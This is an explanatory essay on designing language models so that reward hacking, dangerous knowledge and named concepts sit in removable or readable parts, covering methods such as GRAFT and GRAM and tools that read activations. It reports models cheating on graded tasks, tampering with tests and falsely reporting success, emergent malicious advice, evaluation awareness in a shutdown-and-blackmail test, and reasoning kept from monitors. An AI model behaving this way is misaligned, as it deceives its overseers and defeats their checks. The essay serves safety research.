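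Training can also produce changes far broader than a habit of cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts that in 2025 researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets this as the model acquiring a character-level disposition, because its general abilities stay intact while its conduct changes across many situations.

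By contrast, a model that Anthropic deliberately trained to reward hack cheated on many kinds of graded task but refused to help with a terrorist plot, unless the researchers presented the request as a graded task. The tendency to hack may therefore extend across tasks with a visible grader but not to other situations. A monitor's labels don't determine how broad a tendency the removable adapter will learn.

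Routing can collect a broad disposition only if examples of it produce related updates. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) found some evidence that they do. The model's malicious answers on other subjects had gradients more similar to those of insecure code than to those of closely matched secure code. This didn't always hold when the answers came from a different model.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, showed more directly that a removable part can hold a broad trait. They first train an adapter only on examples of the unwanted trait, then freeze it, attach it while a second adapter learns a task from mixed data, and discard it. In one experiment, the first adapter learned from ordinary chat answers rewritten to be malicious, and the second from reckless advice on extreme sports, translated into French. The final model answered in French and showed less emergent misalignment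 than one trained with inoculation prompting. The first adapter was trained on neither the sports advice nor its translation, so it must have supplied something more general than that content.

Across nine such experiments, on traits including sycophancy and hate speech, three versions of the method gave the best average trade-offs between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one, though the uncertainty was too wide to say by how much. The method also worked on a skill, since a model trained on French text in a cipher learned French without reliably learning the cipher. The method is therefore useful for more than dispositions, but this also means the results aren't evidence that dispositions have a special place in the network.

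### Starting an adapter from a steering vector

GRAFT needs a monitor that recognises at least some hacks. In July 2026, an independent researcher tried to do without one on Qwen3-4B. The idea was to write roughly 20 pairs of honest and hacked solutions and average the difference in the model's activations between the two. This average is a steering vector, a direction that should point towards hacking, and routing could use it instead of a monitor's labels.

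In the first attempt, hacking fell from 32% to zero, but a vector made from texts about vampires and werewolves worked just as well. To save time, the researcher had inserted ready-made hacks into the training, and almost any meaningful direction could distinguish those from the model's own writing. When the model produced the hacks itself, no vector was accurate enough. The best scored 0.45 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and mainly penalises false alarms. A direction fitted to the true labels reached only 0.69.

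*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) had found a much clearer signal in other small models. Wu and Tang computed a "shortcut" direction from pairs of sentences about gaming a measure, none of them about programming. When one hack and one other attempt were picked at random, the hack scored higher 97% of the time, compared with 51 to 57% for control directions such as formality. This measure isn't directly comparable with the one in the July test, which also used a model that had only just begun to hack, whereas Wu and Tang followed models until hacking dominated. A direction that appears clearly only once hacking is established would be of limited use for routing, because the retained weights need protection from the start.

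The July experiment dropped the labels. It gave two LoRA adapters opposite starting points along the hacking direction, in the hope that training would concentrate hacking in the adapter that started towards it. The trained model hacked on 52.9% of test problems with both adapters and on 19.5% after the adapter meant for hacks was deleted, a reduction of about 63%. But when the researcher reversed the starting points, the final model still hacked on only 22%. Much of the reduction may therefore come from deleting half of what the model had learned, regardless of which half.

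Another approach that needs no labelled hacks restricts every update to directions found in a clean training run. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that this delays hacking in mathematical tasks. The method doesn't confine the hacking to a part of the network from which it could be removed.

### Whether GRAFT places a value

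The removable adapter resembles a value in some ways. Switching it on or off changes whether the model solves a problem or cheats, including on problems the monitor never labelled and with a kind of hack absent from training. The agent with two goals in the 2024 grid world could be controlled in a similar way, but GRAFT does this in language models thousands of times larger.

However, only the unwanted disposition has a designated place. The retained adapter learns from everything the monitor doesn't flag, including arithmetic, the answer format, honest effort and any missed hacks. No part of it specifically represents honesty, so a developer can't increase or measure honesty directly. Deletion also removes only what this round of training added. On LeetCode, it returned the model to roughly its original hacking rate, and whatever makes the starting model cheat on a tenth of those problems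 remains in the frozen weights.

Routing the wanted disposition to a named part of the network would need a different kind of label. A monitor can detect a hack from what the model writes, but an honest solution looks the same whatever led to it. A reward-seeking model, OpenAI's term for one that pursues what its grader rewards instead of what the designers intended, also solves problems honestly when it finds no easier way to score. A part that learned from every honest solution would learn to solve problems, and perhaps also some reward-seeking.

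## How the designs compare, and how far they are from frontier language models

The eight designs need very different kinds of labels, and only some of them give a concept's place a name.

| Design | Fixed before training | Labels needed | Does the place have a name? | What remains unnamed | Largest model tested | What it places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottlenecks for images (2020) | A layer that every prediction passes through | Every concept, on every example | Yes, each unit | The layers below, and whatever leaks through the scores | Image classifiers | Topics |
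| Atari agents (2024) | A list of objects and formulas that relate them | Types of object | Yes, each relation | The network that picks actions, until it becomes a decision tree | Small networks for nine games | Topics |
| ArmoRM (2024) | 19 ratings that add up to the reward | Ratings, plus pairs of better and worse answers | Yes, each rating | The language model beneath the ratings | 8 billion weights | Topics (qualities of an answer) |
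| CB-LLM (2024) | A layer of named units near the output | The class of each text | Yes, each unit | A parallel layer in the text generator, and everything below | 8 billion | Topics |
| Steerling-8B (2026) | 33,732 concepts between the top layer and the output | Machine labels on more than a trillion tokens | Yes, each concept | 101,196 further concepts, the residual and all 32 layers | 8 billion | Topics |
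| Gradient routing (2024) | Which weights learn from which examples | A list of words, or labels on some examples | Only the region | What each number in the region means | 0.7 billion | Knowledge, and goals in a toy agent |
| SGTM and GRAM (2025–26) | Reserved weights or a module for each subject | The subject of each document, with gaps allowed | Only the region | The contents of the region, and the shared core | 5 billion | Knowledge |
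| GRAFT (2026) | Two adapters, one of them removable | A monitor's flags on some of the hacks | Only the region | The contents of both adapters, and the frozen model | 32 billion | A disposition |

In the designs that name individual units, those units represent topics, in the broad sense of anything a person can check against the input or the answer. The designs that represent a goal or a disposition only reserve a region of the network for it, without naming individual units. Anderson and colleagues' strategy-game agent and Panacea, which are not in the table, come closer to combining a name with a goal. However, the agent needed an exact value for each kind of reward, and Panacea named only the weight on each preference.

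### The compute gap

The number of weights is a poor guide to how close a design is to the frontier because it leaves out how much text the model learned from. Training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs. The figure for GRAM's largest model, which has 5 billion weights, has to be estimated. GRAM's 800-million-weight model trained on 16 billion tokens, or 20 per weight. At that ratio, the largest model would train on 100 billion tokens, which takes 6 × (5 × 10⁹) × 10¹¹ = 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Figures from the retraining test give about the same number of tokens. The test used half a million tokens, about 0.2% of the largest model's training text on each subject, so each subject had about 250 million tokens and the four together had a billion. The general data was a hundred times larger.

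Frontier developers usually keep their compute secret, but in December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, as the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" may leave out the largest models, and he uses rough guesses for two of them.

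| Frontier run | FLOPs | Multiple of Steerling-8B | Multiple of GRAM's largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10²⁶ | 1,300 | 33,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.0, Nesov's working figure | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3,900 | 100,000 |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run, Nesov's guess | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 20,000 | 500,000 |

The first row is an upper limit, and many Claude models used considerably less compute. A model trained with a tenth of that amount would have used only 130 times as much as Steerling-8B. But Kaplan attributes much of Claude's recent improvement to better algorithms, so each FLOP probably produces more ability at Anthropic than it did in these experiments, and the gap in ability may be wider than the gap in compute.

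To reach 10²⁶ FLOPs with the same ratio of text to weights, Steerling-8B would need about 36 times as many weights and 36 times as much text, or roughly 290 billion weights and 49 trillion tokens. All of that text would need concept labels.

GRAFT avoids most of this gap because it starts from a finished model. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that the Qwen3 models trained on about 36 trillion tokens, so the 32-billion-weight version used roughly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, a fourteenth of 10²⁶. A frontier developer could try GRAFT on an existing model soon. But as the LeetCode results showed, the method does not change what pretraining has put in the frozen weights.

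### Would the cost stay small?

Guide Labs expects the concept module to shrink from 4% of the weights to under 1% in a frontier model, and arithmetic supports this. If a model grows 36-fold, becoming wider and deeper in equal proportion, its hidden state becomes about 3.3 times as long. With the same list of concepts, the module grows by the same factor, so its share falls to about 0.4%. Even if the list also grew 36-fold, the module would take up only about 12% of the weights.

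The performance penalty is harder to predict. Guide Labs describes it as a small, fixed offset, but the largest models in its controlled comparison used about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOPs would take more than 300,000 times as much compute. Even a small offset can take a lot of extra compute to make up. If loss scales as compute to the power −0.06, roughly what the company measured for ordinary left-to-right models, a model whose loss is 1% too high needs 18% more compute to catch up, and one whose loss is 3% too high needs 64% more.

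That would be a lot to give up when the leading US developers are often only a few months apart, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. But the same article reports Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. A company willing to do that might accept a modest loss of efficiency for a safeguard that clearly worked.

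The best argument for GRAM is that removal seemed to get stronger as models grew. Anthropic says that bypassing the protection becomes relatively more difficult and expensive in larger models. The seven model sizes spanned a factor of about 10,000 in compute, and reaching 10²⁶ would take 33,000 times the compute of the largest. The trend would therefore have to continue over a wider range than the one Roland and colleagues observed. Such trends can hold up well, but the prediction depends on which curve is fitted, as Guide Labs' two forecasts of Steerling-8B's loss showed.

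### Who would label a value, and in which text?

The routing methods cope well with missing labels, which matters at the frontier, where nobody could check trillions of tokens by hand.

Machine labelling needn't take much compute either. Running a model takes about two FLOPs per weight per token, and training one takes about six. A labelling model with a hundredth of the main model's weights would add about a third of a percent to the training compute.

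But all of this depends on someone being able to say what the label means. Three very different passages might teach a model something about honesty: an essay on why honesty matters, a scene in a novel where a witness admits to something embarrassing, and a solution to a maths problem in which the writer stops and says that an earlier step was wrong. A labeller that goes by topic would find the essay and perhaps the scene. It would miss the maths solution, which never mentions honesty but may be the best example of honest conduct. And if the witness is a practised liar, the scene might teach the model about lying, about describing liars, or about how the other characters catch them.

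The controlled tests hid labels at random, so they don't show that the method tolerates systematic gaps in labelling. If a labeller consistently misses honesty in mathematics, the region designated for honesty may never learn anything that helps with those cases.

GRAFT suggests getting around the problem by labelling what a model does instead of what a text is about. For example, it is often possible to check whether a program tampered with its tests. This approach works best for misconduct that leaves evidence and is much less useful for labelling good motives.

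Labels could also come from tools that read a model's activations. The July 2026 experiment with steering vectors tested a simple version of this and found no vector accurate enough. Better tools exist now, so the idea is worth trying again. A model trained against such a tool's readings could learn to produce activations that the tool misreads, as the forum critic of Steerling-8B feared, although routing at least wouldn't penalize the model for what the tool finds.

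### Long reinforcement learning

Steerling-8B and GRAM fix their places during pretraining, but frontier models gain much of their ability afterwards. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses, while their scores on AECI, an index that Anthropic computes from many capability tests, were 130, 133 and 140. The contrast is greater among OpenAI's models, for which the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures:

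| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predicted text equally well but scored 15.5 points apart. GPT-4.5 predicted text best but scored below o1 and o3. The companies measure loss on different data, and the test settings varied, but neither is likely to explain differences this large within one company.

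This makes GRAM's results harder to interpret, because they are based entirely on how well models predict text. A model with its virology module off might have a high loss on virology papers, as intended, and still become useful to an attacker after reinforcement learning on general problem-solving. But reinforcement learning may mostly teach a model to make better use of what it already knows, in which case the model would still lack the virology facts it needs. Only a test on a model that has been through both pretraining and reinforcement learning could settle the question.

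Later training can also blur where pretraining placed a concept in the network. Reinforcement learning updates whichever weights help to earn the reward unless developers keep restricting the updates, which requires a label for every attempt the model makes. Even instruction tuning, a much milder intervention, left Steerling-8B's named and unnamed concepts more entangled than they had been at any earlier stage.

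GRAFT shows that routing can work during reinforcement learning, but so far its reinforcement learning tests have used models of up to 8 billion weights on short puzzles. Its 32-billion-weight model learned from recordings. Longer tasks would make the labels cruder. If an agent takes 1,000 steps to fix a program and tampers with the tests only in the last ten, a flag on the whole attempt also sends the other 990 steps to the removable adapter. Deleting that adapter could then delete useful programming skill. The retained adapter can learn that skill from unflagged attempts, but only if there are enough of them. A monitor that flagged individual steps would help if it could tell where the misconduct began.

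Developers increasingly need something like GRAFT. Kaplan warns that limits on pretraining alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where flawed environments can directly train agents to pursue high scores.

### Reasoning that never reaches the named layer

A concept module explains one token at a time, whereas an agent may write thousands before it acts. Suppose an agent writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning about whether to report a failed test and then writes "passed". The module might show that the concepts "software testing" and "success" raised the logit of that word. It wouldn't show where in the 5,000 tokens the agent settled on a false report, or why.

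Some reasoning doesn't appear in the tokens. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Unwritten reasoning takes place in the transformer's layers. In Steerling-8B, all of those layers come before the concept module, which receives only their final result.

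Gradient routing is less vulnerable to this problem because it reserves weights in many or all layers. Deleting a module affects every reasoning step that uses the knowledge it contains, whether or not the model writes that step down. However, a more capable model is better at inferring the missing knowledge.

Silent reasoning also makes unnamed channels more of a concern. Guide Labs found that concepts contributed a larger share of each prediction as compute increased. But that share includes unnamed concepts, so it could keep rising even as more of the model's reasoning moved into parts that nobody can read.

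### Values in words, and tests of the result

Frontier developers currently describe the values they want in ordinary language and then train models to act on them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganised its public description of how its models should behave around five values, including honesty and human agency. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter. According to Mathur, Anthropic is strengthening its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments to improve alignment and, before adopting major algorithmic advances, assesses whether they would make models harder to monitor.

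Neither approach specifies where in the network honesty should be represented. One advantage is that a company can change the values it trains for by revising a document and training the model further. A developer that had built a list of values into the architecture might have to repeat pretraining whenever the list changed.

The drawback is that developers have to judge from behaviour whether the training worked. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's recent models improved with size on an automated misalignment score, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). But Kaplan cautions that the models are increasingly aware of being tested. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test would get the same score as one that behaves well everywhere.

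### Translating activations into text

Anthropic uses post-hoc tools to look for this kind of awareness. One of them, the natural language autoencoder, dates from May 2026 and has two parts, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. The first part describes one of the model's activations in English, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both together, with a higher reward for a closer match.

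Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used this method to translate the model's activations into text during a test in which the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model declined to blackmail him, gave an ethical reason and never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but its translated activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In ten of 16 evaluations, the translations showed awareness of being tested more than 5% of the time. In most of the 16, the model's own words showed almost no such awareness.

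Training rewards these tools for descriptions that are useful to the second part, whether or not they are true. In principle, training could produce a private code between the two parts, in which the choice between two synonyms carries information about the activation. This is much the same problem as leakage. The translations read like plausible thoughts, but that isn't evidence that they are accurate.

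The big advantage over a designed concept layer is that nobody has to choose the concepts in advance. Lindsey describes a growing need to investigate incidents such as attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often learn only afterwards which concept they should have been watching. Only eight of Steerling-8B's labels concern alignment, so its library probably wouldn't contain the concept they needed.

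Post-hoc tools can also work below the top layer. The Jacobian lens estimates how small changes to a hidden state would affect the model's later output. It averages these estimates over many positions to get one linear map per layer, which converts a hidden state into a list of words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

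These tools reflect a change of aims. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how networks function, and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

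### Designed places in production

No frontier developer has said publicly that it has released a model with a location designed to hold a named concept. Anthropic hasn't applied GRAM to any production model. The closest thing to commercial use is Guide Labs' invitation-only platform, which runs a tuned version of Steerling-8B. ArmoRM has many users, but it only scores other models' answers.

The absence is easy to explain even if the designs work. GRAM is only a few months old and GRAFT is newer, and a developer would have to commit to GRAM before an expensive pretraining run. GRAFT requires much less commitment, so it is more likely to reach production first.

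### Readable neurons

Designing a network to represent concepts in set places would matter less if ordinary networks already represented them in units that people can interpret. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model far larger than Steerling-8B. Their work accompanies Cammarata's essay, which reports a preliminary audit of another model, Qwen3-32B, in which about 90% of neuron "poles" had one main function. A neuron in these models can output positive or negative numbers, and each sign counts as a pole.

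Tigges and colleagues first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They call this effect modest, but by the rule used above for Guide Labs' models, a model would need about 60% more compute to make up for it. The weak activations therefore evidently contribute to the model's predictions.

They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, one neuron responds mainly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes.

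Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested whether another model could use the descriptions to predict what the neurons would do:

- The model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that was possible to repair.
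- Texts written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The second test is the most convincing because it checks whether a description captures what the rest of the network uses. The first is easier than it sounds, since a random passage is unlikely to mention Colorado. Telling Colorado from Utah would be harder. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work an important advance but warns against comparing the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that an earlier project had explained, because the two figures measure different things.

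These findings weaken the case for concept layers more than the case for routing. A developer who wants to know whether a passage is about Mediterranean food could look for a suitable neuron in a finished frontier model, without reducing its performance or needing a list of concepts. With Steerling-8B, each named concept has a fixed place in the model, and its contribution to the output can be calculated exactly. But providing these features makes training more demanding throughout, and the concept names, too, are only rough descriptions.

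Routing serves a different purpose, which is to make the relevant weights separable in advance so that developers can remove specific knowledge. Knowledge of virology presumably involves a great many neurons, and being able to read them doesn't make it possible to remove them cleanly. If each has a few other uses, deleting them all would damage those as well. Readable neurons might still help with routing, for instance by showing what a removable adapter has learned before developers delete it.

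Readable neurons do not solve the main difficulty in determining a model's values, because a neuron that fires on dishonest statements could be in a model that avoids making them or in one that makes them.

### Sparse weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried a design between the two approaches. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained language models in which most weights must be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They set how sparse the connections would be but didn't name any concepts or choose where in the network to put them.

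After training, the researchers cut each model down to the parts it needs for a simple task, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the matching mark. In the resulting circuit, one neuron detects that a quotation has opened, and another records whether the mark is single or double. An attention head then copies that information to the end of the quotation, where the model writes the closing mark. Such circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

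A person can follow this computation from start to finish, which none of the larger designs in the table allows. But making the models sparser also made them less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, though Gao and colleagues say it is still hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Steerling-8B has at least 80 times as many weights. The researchers have also begun to link sparse models to ordinary ones, so that a readable circuit in a sparse model could help explain an ordinary one, but they describe those results as preliminary.
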